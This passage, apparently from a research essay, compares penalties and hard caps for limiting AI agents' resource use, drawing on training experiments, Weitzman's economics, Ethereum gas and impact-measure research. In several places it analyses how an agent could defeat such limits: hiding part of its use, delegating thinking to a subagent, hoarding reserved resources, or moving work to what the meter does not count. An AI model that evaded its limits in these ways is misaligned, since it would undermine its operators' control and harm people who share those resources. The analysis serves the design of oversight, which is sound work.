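| Original model | 5,176 | 51.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 3,277 | 47.2% |
| Cutoff tightened in stages | 2,819 | 49.7% |
| Adaptive penalty, budget of 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.3% |

The adaptive penalty clearly beat the fixed one but only narrowly beat the staged cutoff. Training also stopped every answer at about 4,000 tokens, so the adaptive method was not a pure penalty. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues penalized every token instead of only those beyond the budget, answers shrank to a few useless words early in training. The model partly recovered but ended up less accurate and gave longer answers.

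The budget limited only the average. The model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 3,976 tokens on AIME problems. An operator who needed every answer to stay under 2,000 tokens would still need a cutoff.

LACONIC's comparison did not include DLER, but both used the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the same training problems. On MATH, the DLER version averaged 1,652 tokens and scored 2.6 points above the original model, while the LACONIC version averaged 1,636 tokens and scored 1.0 point below it. The training runs differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence for DLER's claim that the learning algorithm matters more than the form of the limit.

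### Agents that train with many budgets

In October 2026, Lamb and colleagues published experiments using models of 4 and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps, with a budget on tokens, app calls or steps. In BabyAI, it moves around a small grid and handles objects, with a budget on turns. The budget varied from run to run, so an agent had to adapt to the one it saw.

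They compared ten rewards that depended on the budget with one that only rewarded success. For each budget, they measured how often the agent succeeded without exceeding it, then how far each reward fell short of the best one. These are the average shortfalls for six of the ten:

| Reward | Treatment of resource use | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Adaptive charge for any overrun, plus a charge that grows with its size | 2.92 |
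| Gate | Run may continue over budget but earns 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Charge per unit from the first unit | 3.75 |
| Gate-Neg | Run may continue over budget but earns −1 | 6.00 |
| Trunc | Run stops at the budget | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Charge per unit of overrun only | 14.01 |

Comparing Gate with Trunc tests how closely a step-shaped penalty matches a cutoff. Both reward only success within budget, but Gate lets the agent continue past the budget. If another run at the same task succeeds within budget, training then makes the actions in the overrun less likely. Trunc ends the run before those actions occur, so the agent learns nothing from them. Trunc is quicker to train, but its agents did about four points worse on average.

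Linear-Mag performs poorly because its penalty for overruns is too low. The penalty rises to 0.5 when the agent has used twice its budget and stays there. A successful run that exceeds its budget by 20% still gets a reward of 0.9, so the agent has little reason to give up such a success to stay within budget. Dual adds a penalty that applies to any overrun, regardless of size, and rises at each budget that the agent exceeds in more than 5% of runs. When every run in a group overruns, this added penalty cannot help because it lowers all their rewards equally, but the size-based penalty still distinguishes a small overrun from a large one.

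The strict reward Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance. Its success rate was lower, possibly because agents became cautious near the limit, where stopping early earns 0 and continuing risks −1.

These rankings are uncertain because most methods had only one training run in each setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated Linear-Mag with different random seeds, its results at intermediate budgets varied by about ten points. But the benefit of training with a budget did not depend on any one ranking. Without this training, the larger model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 steps, even though it could see its budget. The better-trained agents also did well with budgets they had not trained on and, without retraining, on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

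### Fixed stakes and a meter out of reach

None of these experiments tests whether a model would evade its limit. The training software counts the tokens, and a model that only writes out mathematics cannot change the count or obtain tokens elsewhere. Success also earns the same reward on every task, so the results do not show whether higher stakes would outweigh a penalty or increase the incentive to evade a cap.

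Most of the models in these experiments were small, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained one with 32 billion parameters. Its answers shortened from 6,941 tokens to 4,313, and its accuracy fell by about one point. Lamb and colleagues report that developers of frontier models use both linear and step-shaped penalties. The developers of Kimi K3, for example, used step-shaped rewards to train a separate model for each level of effort, then combined the models into one.

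Training can still push a model to use more of whatever the penalty or budget doesn't count. Li and colleagues counted the whole response because a model penalised only for the length of its reasoning could move that reasoning into the final answer. In AppWorld, agents with a step budget could make several app calls in one step. Agents trained only for success made about one call per step at every budget. Several agents trained with budget-based rewards made about 1.9 calls per step when they had ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The prompt had recommended combining calls, so they were not evading the budget. But a reward that counts only steps would reinforce this behaviour just as strongly if the operator had also wanted to limit calls.

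## Prices versus quantities in environmental economics

In the training experiments, a right answer earned the same reward on every question, so the designers knew how much each one was worth. An operator who gives agents real jobs usually knows less. More tokens might be very valuable in one run and nearly worthless in the next, and only the agent may be able to tell. Its resource use can also harm other people, for example by slowing down a server they share.

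Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control. A regulator can tax each tonne that a firm emits or cap the firm's emissions, but doesn't know how much cutting back would cost the firm. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked which works better. A tax and a cap can lead to the same result when the regulator knows everything, so one can work better than the other only when the regulator lacks information.

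### Weitzman's model

To apply the model to AI, replace the regulator with an overseer, the firm with an agent, and emissions with resource use. A tax then becomes a resource penalty with a constant rate. The benefit and harm from one more unit depend on x, the number of units already used:

- Marginal benefit: a + θ − b·x
- Marginal harm: d + h·x

The slopes b and h show how quickly the benefit falls and the harm rises. The agent knows θ, which is how far the value of resources in this run differs from the average. The overseer knows only that θ averages zero and has variance σ². The agent's objective includes the benefit but not the harm, which falls on others. The overseer wants to maximise the total benefit minus the total harm:

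W(x) = (a + θ − d)·x − (b + h)·x²/2

Under a cap, the overseer has to choose a single amount that applies to all values of θ. The best choice is B = (a − d)/(b + h), where the average marginal benefit equals the marginal harm. If the cap always binds, the agent always uses B units.

Under a penalty, the agent stops using the resource when its marginal benefit falls to the penalty rate, c, so it uses (a + θ − c)/b units. The rate changes the agent's average use but not how much its use varies around that average. The best rate therefore makes average use equal to B, and at that rate the agent uses B + θ/b units.

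Moving from B to B + θ/b changes W by

θ·(θ/b) − (b + h)·(θ/b)²/2 = θ²·(b − h)/(2b²)

The average of θ² is σ², so the expected advantage of a penalty over a cap is

σ²·(b − h)/(2b²)

The penalty is better than the cap if the benefit falls faster than the harm rises, and worse if it falls more slowly. A larger σ² increases the advantage of whichever is better.

### Why steeply rising harm favours a cap

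Suppose a is 14, b is 1 and d is 2, and θ is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so σ² is 4. The table compares harm that rises slowly with harm that rises steeply:

| | Slowly rising harm (h = 0.5) | Steeply rising harm (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap | 8 | 3 |
| Best penalty rate | 6 | 11 |
| Use under the penalty | 10 or 6 | 5 or 1 |
| Ideal use | 9.33 or 6.67 | 3.5 or 2.5 |
| Average net value under the cap | 48 | 18 |
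| Average net value under the penalty | 49 | 14 |

The penalty wins by 1 when h is 0.5, and the cap wins by 4 when h is 3.

When resources become more valuable, the agent should use more, but only until the rising harm offsets the extra benefit. Ideal use therefore changes by θ/(b + h). A capped agent doesn't respond, while a penalised agent responds too much, by θ/b, because its penalty rate stays the same as the harm rises. Overreacting is a smaller mistake than not responding when harm rises slowly, but three times as large a mistake when harm rises steeply.

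A penalty also works badly when the benefit curve is nearly flat (b close to zero), because a small surprise then changes the agent's use enormously. If b is very large, the agent uses about the same amount under either limit, so the choice hardly matters. Weitzman concluded that a badly chosen price can be disastrous in more situations than a badly chosen quantity. In one of his examples, a rescue operation needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest suppliers, but too few aircraft might turn up.

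### Setting the level wrong

The overseer may also be wrong about the averages. If average use is e units from the best level, the expected loss is (b + h)·e²/2 under either limit, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

Suppose the overseer thinks d is 2 when it is really 5. With steeply rising harm, the overseer still sets a cap of 3 or a penalty of 11, and average use is 3 under both. The ideal average is 2.25, so both limits lose about 1.1 from this mistake. Uncertainty about the harm affects both limits equally as long as it is unrelated to θ, so Weitzman's formula has no term for it.

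The comparison changes if the value of resources is related to the harm each unit does. A penalty lets the agent use more when resources are valuable, which is a mistake if each unit also does more harm in those runs. In the example with slowly rising harm, the penalty loses its advantage if the marginal harm is 0.5 above average whenever θ is +2 and 0.5 below average whenever θ is −2.

Misjudging the benefit has different effects under the two limits. Suppose the overseer thinks a is 14 when it is 18. The additional losses are:

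| | Loss under the cap | Loss under the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly rising harm | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Steeply rising harm | 2 | 18 |

With steeply rising harm, the agent's average use under the penalty is 7 units when it should be 4.

Weitzman accepts that his comparison of prices and quantities doesn't matter if planners can continually adjust their instructions and producers respond at once. Similarly, an AI operator who can immediately correct a penalty or cap avoids the losses from setting it at the wrong level. Operators can usually change a limit between runs, which is much faster than passing an environmental law. But an agent may do most of its harm in a single run, before anyone sees a reason to change the limit.

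Quantity limits can also have an advantage over prices when policy is revised over time and users can save their allowances. Pizer and Prest's *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* models firms that can trade permits across time. These firms keep the current permit price equal to the price they expect later, so a government can reach the best outcome in every period by repeatedly updating the quantity. A fixed tax doesn't allow this because its rate stays the same until the next update. To get a similar effect, an AI operator would need to let agents carry unused tokens into later runs, which most caps don't allow.

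### Several agents sharing one resource

Penalties do better when many agents share a resource and have different needs. Suppose n agents share a server, each with its own independent θ, and the marginal harm depends on their average use. A penalty's advantage over giving each agent the same cap is then, per agent,

σ²/(2b) − h·σ²/(2b²·n)

In the example with steeply rising harm, the penalty's advantage over the cap is 2 − 6/n, where n is the number of agents. The penalty is worse by 4 with one agent, equal with three and better by 1.4 with ten. With several agents, those with more valuable work use more while others use less, so much of the variation in total use cancels out.

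The overseer can do better still by capping the total and letting the agents trade shares of it. With ten agents, trading beats separate caps by 1.8 per agent, while the penalty beats them by 1.4. Weitzman credits this arrangement to J. H. Dales, who proposed a market in pollution rights.

The benefit of a penalty shrinks if the agents' surprises are correlated. If every agent has the same θ, ten agents behave like one, and the penalty is again worse than the cap by 4. Copies of the same language model might well have correlated surprises, because they could all misread a document in the same way.

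### Agents that misjudge what resources are worth

In Weitzman's model, the firm knows its own costs, and those costs are real. An AI agent, by contrast, might overestimate the value of more resources, or its objective might differ from what the task is worth to people.

Suppose the agent acts on θ plus an error, which averages zero, has variance τ² and is unrelated to θ. A capped agent still uses B units, so the error does no damage as long as the cap binds. A penalised agent responds to the error as though it were real, and the penalty's advantage becomes

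σ²·(b − h)/(2b²) − τ²·(b + h)/(2b²)

With slowly rising harm, this is 1 − 0.75·τ², so the cap is better once τ² exceeds about 1.33. The agent's errors can then make the cap better even when they are much smaller than the real differences between runs. Even if the harm doesn't rise at all, a penalty is better only when the real differences have a larger variance than the errors.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxing AI developers an amount equal to the harm doesn't lead to the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they expect. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system should go through controlled testing, then use the results to decide whether its developer may release it.

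The agent also has to respond to the penalty as the model assumes, and the agents Sun and colleagues tested didn't seem to. An agent might also evade the penalty by hiding some of its use. If it hides half, a rate of 6 has the same effect as a rate of 3. In the example with slowly rising harm, average use then rises from 8 units to 11, and average net value falls from 49 to 42.25, below the 48 under an effective cap.

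Evasion can defeat a cap as well as a penalty, but enforcing the two may require different measurements. Weitzman points out that a price is at a disadvantage when the exact amount is hard to measure but it is easy to check whether someone has exceeded a limit. His example is pollution seeping into the ground from an open-pit mine, where the amount that escapes is hard to measure but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, an operator may find it easier to deny an agent access to a second server than to measure its use of every server it can reach.

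### Jumps and large surprises

Weitzman's formula assumes that the marginal curves are roughly straight near the best level and that surprises are small enough for this approximation to hold. Harm may instead jump at a threshold. A shared server might slow down only a little up to a certain load and crash beyond it. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Near such a threshold, a cap can keep use on the safe side, while a penalty risks an overreaction.

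The benefit curve may also have jumps. In the earlier example with three plans, no constant penalty rate could get the agent to choose the middle one. Weitzman similarly finds that prices control output poorly when producers have only a few techniques to choose from.

Large surprises can make the formula misleading even when it is accurate near the best level. In the running example, suppose each unit causes harm of 1, and going above 50 units crashes a server, causing a further 5,000. The stakes are 100 in 90% of runs and 10,000 in the other 10%. At nine units, the marginal benefit is falling and the marginal harm is flat, so the formula favours a penalty. But with a penalty of 1, the agent uses 99 units in every high-stakes run and crashes the server.

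### Charging exactly for the harm

The comparison so far covers only a constant penalty rate and a single cap. *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (Kang, 2026) cites Kaplow and Shavell's (2002) objection that a more flexible price can beat both. If the penalty for x units equals the total harm they do, d·x + h·x²/2, the agent takes the harm fully into account and chooses the ideal amount for every θ. In the example with steeply rising harm, this raises the average net value to 18.5, compared with 18 under the cap and 14 under the constant penalty.

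Weitzman set aside such schedules because they would be complicated to communicate and administer. This reason is weaker for software, since a designer can add any formula to a reward. But the designer has to know the harm curve, and the task has to be weighted correctly in the agent's objective.

Kang considers a regulator with much less information, who knows how much people want a product and the average harm per unit, but not whether heavy users do more or less harm per unit than light users. The regulator can choose any schedule of charges and wants the best result in the worst case. Kang proves that the best policy is a ceiling with no charge below it. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the heaviest users, so a ceiling on their use limits the damage.

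Suppose an operator knows that harm per unit, averaged across 100 runs, is 1, and that the largest run uses 500 units. If that run is the only harmful one, it does 100 harm per unit, or 50,000 in total. Capping every run at 9 units would limit the worst-case total to 900.

If the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per unit, the best policy is instead a uniform tax equal to the average harm. An operator might know this if its longest runs were offline calculations and its short ones sent messages to customers.

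Kang also applies this approach to Weitzman's pollution problem, assuming that cutting each unit of pollution brings the same benefit. Weitzman's formula favours a price in that case, but Kang finds that a fixed quantity gives the best worst-case result. The conclusions differ because Weitzman averages over uncertainties that he assumes are unrelated, while Kang prepares for the most harmful relationship between them. Kang stresses that the result applies to regulators who have little information and want a worst-case guarantee. An operator with good records of past runs could reasonably prefer to average, as Weitzman does.

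### Combining a price with a cap

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty*, proposed giving firms pollution licences, charging a fee for emissions above them, and paying firms for licences they leave unused. The fee protects firms if cutting pollution turns out to be very expensive. The payment encourages them to cut further if it turns out to be cheap.

In the example with steeply rising harm, the overseer could allow three units, charge 12.5 for each extra unit and pay 9.5 for each unused one. The agent would then use 3.5 units when θ is +2 and 2.5 when θ is −2, which is ideal in both cases. This scheme works perfectly here only because θ has two possible values. With more values, the two rates would approximate the rising harm with steps.

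Pizer (2002), in *Combining Price and Quantity Controls to Mitigate Global Climate Change*, studied a simpler combination of the two controls, often called a safety valve, in which firms can buy extra permits at a fixed price. In his simulations, the best carbon tax produced a worldwide gain of $337 billion, compared with $69 billion for the best fixed quantity of permits. The best combination did only slightly better than the tax. But when the quantity was set too strictly, adding a safety valve greatly reduced the damage, which may matter more in practice.

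A safety valve turns a cap into a penalty on overruns, so it cannot guarantee that any single run stays below a fixed amount. An operator who needs that guarantee can charge a penalty throughout and also set a hard cap at the dangerous level. These are the results for the server that crashes above 50 units:

| Limit | Units used at stakes of 100 | Units used at stakes of 10,000 | Average net value |
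|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 9 | 99 | 553 |
| Cap of 32, the best cap alone | 32 | 32 | 1,025 |
| Penalty of 3.85 | 4.1 | 50 | 1,044 |
| Penalty of 1 and cap of 50 | 9 | 50 | 1,048 |

The penalty prevents waste in ordinary runs, and the cap prevents a crash in high-stakes ones. A penalty of 3.85 alone does almost as well as the two together, but only if the overseer knows the highest stakes the agent will ever perceive. Under that penalty, an agent that mistook stakes of 100 for a million would use about 509 units and crash the server, whereas the cap would stop it at 50.

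### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of transactions and runs programs, combines a price with a cap. It measures computation in units called gas. Users pay for the gas their transactions use, and each block of transactions has a gas limit.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, applied Weitzman's argument to the network in the slides *Transaction fee economics*. A transaction benefits its sender but burdens other computers on the network, now and in the future. The slides conclude that the best policy is rarely a pure price or a pure quantity. Digitopoly's *Buterin on blockchain transaction fee economics* (2018) reports that Buterin estimated a U-shaped curve for the marginal social cost of larger blocks. The post's author thought the network was probably on the flat part of the curve, where a price would work better, although most blockchains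 fixed the quantity.

Buterin proposed a minimum fee that would adjust to keep blocks half full on average. Ethereum adopted the resulting design in 2021. Its *EIP 1559 FAQ* describes a long-term target for average gas use and a hard cap on each block at twice that target. Everyone pays a base fee per unit of gas, and the network destroys the fee. The fee rises after a block that exceeds the target and falls after one below it. The base fee therefore works like a learned multiplier, while the cap applies to every block.

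How fast the price adjusts also matters. The base fee rises by 12.5% after a completely full block, so six full blocks in a row double it. Ndiaye estimates from transaction data in *Blockchain Price vs. Quantity Controls* that a rise of about 8% would be better, in which case the fee would take about nine full blocks to double.

Ndiaye also adapts Weitzman's comparison to blockchains and concludes that uncertain demand favours a price. In this model, the cost of processing a unit doesn't rise with the size of the block, much like a constant marginal harm. The conclusion might not hold if larger blocks put increasing strain on the network. Ndiaye finds that a price loses some of its advantage if costs are high when demand is high, or if the cryptocurrency users pay in fluctuates in value.

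*Gas Fees on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) gives a reason to keep the cap. If the fee is wrong, businesses may move to other blockchains, but better pricing could bring them back. A network that fails because it exceeds its hardware limits seems harder to repair. The argument is informal, but it fits Weitzman's case for a cap where harm rises steeply.

The right cap changes as hardware and software improve. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (2026) reports that Ethereum developers were considering raising the cap from 60 million units of gas per block to as much as 200 million. *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they had planned to try the higher cap on a test network in October but postponed the test to investigate a related change to gas charges.

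Gas also depends on accurate measurement. It combines computation, storage and other resources into one number, using a fixed charge for each operation. Attackers have overloaded the network with operations whose charges were too low for the resources they used, and developers had to correct the charges by hand. A cap on total gas did not prevent these attacks because it was based on the same charges.

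Senders also set a maximum amount of gas for each transaction. If the transaction runs out of gas, the network undoes its changes but keeps the fee. The sender never ends up with a half-finished transaction, whereas an agent that runs out of tokens while moving a database can leave the move half-finished.

### When people treat a fine as a price

Weitzman's model assumes that a price only adds to the cost of an action. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that a price can also change how people see the action. In *A Fine Is a Price*, they studied ten Israeli day-care centres. Four weeks into the study, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups eventually rose to about twice their earlier level, and they stayed high after the centres removed the fine.

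One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about making the teachers wait, and the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they could buy. Another is that parents hadn't known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild.

Fines and taxes can reduce the behavior they target. Haselhuhn, Pope and colleagues (2012) found in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior* that video-rental customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next films on time. Larger fees had a stronger effect, though the effect faded quickly. Homonoff (2018) found in *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?* that a tax of five cents per disposable shopping bag reduced the share of customers using one by more than 40 percentage points. The day-care result therefore shows that a small charge can weaken a limit people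 already respect, but not that it usually will.

Whether language-model agents react similarly is uncertain. An agent trained on human writing might read "each call after the fiftieth costs one cent" as permission to make more calls, whereas "do not make more than fifty calls" sounds like a prohibition. A penalty that affects only the training reward and does not appear in the prompt wouldn't give the agent this cue. An operator who means to prohibit something should say so and enforce the prohibition, even if there is also a charge.

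### Caps that people expect someone to raise

A cap can also lose its effect if those under it expect to be rescued when they exceed it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies. These firms had budgets, but the state usually rescued them when they made losses. Their managers came to expect this, so they had little reason to control costs.

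*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why even a lender that wants to be strict may keep funding a bad project. The money already spent can't be recovered, so finishing the project may be better than abandoning it. Borrowers who foresee this start projects that the lender would have rejected at the outset. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) applies the idea to market economies as well, including the rescue of failing banks.

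The earlier database move, worth 100 when complete and −50 when half done, shows how this could happen with an agent. Suppose the move takes 20 units and each costs the operator 8. The whole move would cost 160, more than it is worth, so the operator sets a cap of 12 units to prevent it. If the agent starts anyway and reaches the cap, finishing would cost another 64 but raise the outcome from −50 to 100. The operator then does best by raising the cap, even though the move should never have started.

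An agent can deliberately exploit an increase in its cap only if it expects one. It could learn to expect increases if training often gave it more resources after it ran out. An agent that plans could also predict them from the operator's incentives. Raising a cap once, as in Avilla's example of the market report, doesn't make the cap soft if the agent had no reason to count on the increase.

Dewatripont and Maskin found that spreading credit among several lenders can make rescues less attractive and so discourage bad projects, but it can also discourage good projects that take a long time to pay off. An AI operator could similarly let someone who doesn't benefit from finishing the job decide whether to raise the cap, though that person might also refuse worthwhile extensions. Designing the work so that the agent can stop without leaving damage removes much of the pressure to raise the cap.

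### Proposals to tax or cap AI

Several writers have proposed prices or quantities that would apply to companies that develop or use AI, rather than to an agent's objective. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the total compute available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy and sell permits, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer for the same amount of compute. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a market of this kind to reward efficiency, because they think the race for scale has shut out academics and smaller companies and increased environmental harm.

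In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for a price instrument, a surcharge on AI model use collected at the point of sale. Their main concern is that automation could erode tax revenue and lower living standards. A tax meant to raise revenue doesn't need to keep use at any particular level, so Weitzman's criterion matters less for it.

The choice between a price and a cap matters much more if the aim is to prevent a sudden disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, argues that a tax would not help against an AI that was rapidly getting out of control. A company selling it computing power might cut it off at some point, but a tax collector would not arrive in time. He adds that compute is quickly becoming cheaper, so even a substantial tax might only cause a short delay. Both points support a cutoff over a price for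 this danger, provided the AI cannot get compute elsewhere.

Christoph argues for permits mainly because compute is easy to count, and does not use Weitzman's comparison of slopes, which would require estimating how quickly harm rises with compute. For carbon, Pizer's simulations favoured a tax because the harm from another tonne rises slowly. The harm from AI might rise much more steeply if some dangerous ability appears only above a certain scale, but regulators may not be able to identify that scale from compute alone. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers could split their work to stay below a threshold. Adjusting the permits for each developer's safeguards is meant to bring what the regulator counts closer to the risk.

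## Resource use as a proxy for impact

Christoph's proposed permits use compute as a stand-in for risk. Similarly, the designer of a single agent can treat resource use as a stand-in for impact, limiting the agent's resources in the hope that it won't change the world more than its task requires.

### The case for the proxy

Impact is hard to define. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides the problem into three parts: choosing a default world to compare with, measuring the difference, and predicting it. If the default is the world in which the agent does nothing from now on, a self-driving car entering a bend is compared with a world in which it crashes. If the measure is how much matter moves, an AI might calculate that its actions have nudged the Earth slightly and that the planets' orbits will differ noticeably within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be a trivial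 impact compared with that much displaced mass.

An AI's impact is also hard to predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter chooses Alice over Bob, partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They argue that making the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. The measure should therefore count only effects that someone could have predicted.

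Resource use avoids these problems. Its default is zero, it can be measured in tokens, dollars or hours, and measuring it requires no forecasting. Large changes to the world usually take energy, money, computation or many actions, so an agent that uses little of each should usually change little.

Houshalter offered the penalty on computing power in *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* as a simpler alternative to Armstrong's work on reduced impact, calling that work "quite elaborate and complicated". Eric Drexler made a related argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Abilities that a task doesn't need still use resources, so developers who penalise resource use while optimising a system will tend to remove them. A system with little spare capacity for planning is less able to form a perverse plan. But Drexler also penalises unintended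 effects on people, and assumes that the system's objective is limited in space, time and scope.

### Whether less computation means less danger

Houshalter argues for the penalty on the grounds that a weaker intelligence could have found any plan that takes little computation. The argument relies on the claim that nobody worries about other humans taking over the world, because humans aren't intelligent enough to do it.

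*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) uses a slot machine to illustrate how a penalty on thinking could make an agent search less. The player buys tickets, each carrying a random number between 0 and 1, and can cash in the best one at any time. Suppose the payoff equals the number on the ticket and each ticket costs k. If the best ticket so far is b, the next one improves on it by (1 − b)²/2 on average, so the player should stop once b reaches 1 − √(2k). When a ticket costs 0.02, the player stops at 0.8 or above, after five tickets on average. When it costs 0.0002, the player stops at 0.98 or above, after about 50. If the tickets are candidate plans, an agent with a high penalty on thinking accepts a merely good plan while still maximising its objective.

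Now suppose one plan in 1,000 does terrible damage but scores a perfect 1. An agent that stops searching when it finds a plan scoring at least 0.8 chooses a damaging plan about 0.5% of the time. With a threshold of 0.98, this rises to about 5%. If computation carried no penalty, the agent would search until it found a damaging plan. Less computation does reduce the danger when damaging plans are rare and the agent has to search for them.

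This calculation assumes that the agent draws plans at random. If its search instead reaches crude, damaging plans before careful ones, a penalty on computation leads it to accept the damaging ones. Even a weak intelligence can find some dangerous plans, such as arson. A trained model may also need very little computation to reproduce a dangerous plan from its training data, because someone else has already worked it out.

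The kind of thinking an AI does may matter more than the amount. Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle* (2017) recommends the plan that requires the least dangerous cognition from the AI. For example, an AI might usually search for strategies within one field and search across every field only rarely, with its operators' permission. A token count can't distinguish these two kinds of search when they use the same number of tokens.

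A similar idea appears in research on speed priors, which favour programs that reach their answers quickly. Some researchers hope that deception takes extra computation, so that a preference for speed would discourage it. But *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cautions that these ideas come from abstract models of computation, and it isn't clear how well they apply to neural networks.

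Kinniment also warns that an agent may escape the penalty by delegating its thinking, and would then go back to searching as hard as it can. A high penalty makes this less likely at any one decision, because the agent may accept an ordinary plan before it finds the escape. But the risk adds up over many decisions. If the chance of escape is 1% at each decision, the chance of at least one escape in 100 decisions is about 63%.

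### Cheap triggers and expensive calculations

An agent can use fewer than a dozen tokens to tell a large mailing list that a bank is insolvent. If the bank's depositors believe the message, they may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. The depositors would take thousands of actions, but the agent's meter would record only the message. The bank's failure is a predictable effect of that message, so a good impact measure should count it.

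Resource use can also overstate impact, though this error is less dangerous. Suppose an agent spends a month of processor time checking whether a very large number is prime, then prints "yes" or "no". It uses a lot of electricity and warms the room, but changes almost nothing else. A strict limit on computation would rule out this harmless job and still allow the message about the bank.

Armstrong and Levinstein would leave the AI's own electricity consumption out of the facts they use to measure its impact, because that consumption differs depending on whether the AI is switched on, whatever the AI does. They would accept a whole county's electricity consumption as one of these facts, provided that the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

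### When care costs extra

The plan that uses the fewest resources can also do the most damage. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) repeats a well-known example in which a robot breaks a vase because it stands on the robot's shortest path. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the way round takes 14, any penalty per step favours breaking the vase, and a higher penalty favours it more strongly.

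Measuring resource use over a longer period sometimes helps. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to move one block to a red region and then another to a blue region. A short-sighted planner moves an unrelated block out of the way into the blue region, then has to move it again before the second task. A planner that allows for future tasks puts the unrelated block somewhere else, which takes slightly more effort at first. A penalty that covered both tasks would favour the second planner. Such a penalty wouldn't save the vase, because none of the robot's later tasks needs it.

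Care can take extra computation as well. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a pavement that has a 10% chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. To save computation, its planner might ignore the possibility of sliding. If the robot then slides, it must work out a new plan while in the street, which is dangerous. Planning for every outcome in advance would avoid this but take far more computation. Extra computation doesn't guarantee care, though. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the most thorough run damaged a code repository.

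### Using resources and acquiring them

Suppose an agent reserves 100 processors on a shared cluster and runs its job on nine. With a penalty of 1 per processor used, it loses 9, although nobody else can use the other 91. The agent has a reason to hold the spare processors, since the job may be harder than expected, and holding them adds nothing to its penalty.

A resource penalty can reward hoarding if its meter is badly designed. For example, if the meter records net spending, an agent that earns $500 and spends $9 has a reading of −$491, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

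Acquiring resources usually uses some, but the amount used may not grow in proportion to the amount acquired. An agent may be able to reserve 100 processors with a single request, just as it would reserve one, so a penalty on use may not deter hoarding. A hard cap on use has the same weakness, because an agent limited to using nine processors can still hold another 91 idle. To prevent hoarding, a designer has to limit what the agent holds, through either a recurring penalty on the resources it controls or a cap on them.

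### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server, and all five of these plans would work:

| Plan | Steps | Hours of other people's work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the largest folder without reading it | 2 | 400 |
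| Ask the owners which files they no longer need | 20 | 1 |
| Compress old files | 30 | 3 |
| Move files to a new disk | 60 | 10 |
| Move the whole company to a new system | 5,000 | 2,000 |

An agent that minimises steps deletes the folder, because that plan saves steps by leaving out the checks that make the others safe. Across the last four plans, the damage does rise with the number of steps. Those are the plans a sensible employee would consider, so someone who studied how employees work might conclude that steps are a good proxy for damage.

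Impact measures have the same weakness. Arbital notes that an AI trying to reduce its impact in the twentieth decimal place would tend to break any measure with even a subtle flaw. An agent that optimises less hard is less likely to exploit such a flaw. But even a plan that takes little effort can have an enormous impact if it creates a powerful subagent.

### What impact measures count

An impact measure tries to track the change itself. Alexander Turner's measure, attainable utility, tracks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Relative reachability, which Naiff and Goel also review, tracks only losses in the agent's ability to bring about other states of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, between worlds with and without the AI. All three take much more calculation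 than a resource meter:

| Measure | What someone must calculate |
|---|---|
| Resource use | A running total |
| Billions of facts | An estimate of each fact with the AI on and with it off |
| Attainable utility | For each other goal, the best achievable result after the action and after doing nothing |
| Relative reachability | For every possible state, how soon the agent could reach it from its current state and from the default one |

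Judging one action by attainable utility with 100 other goals takes 200 values, each of which requires solving a separate planning problem. The number of values grows even faster for relative reachability. A world of only 20 on–off switches has over a million states, so an exact calculation would need more than two million values. Any agent in the real world would have to approximate these calculations.

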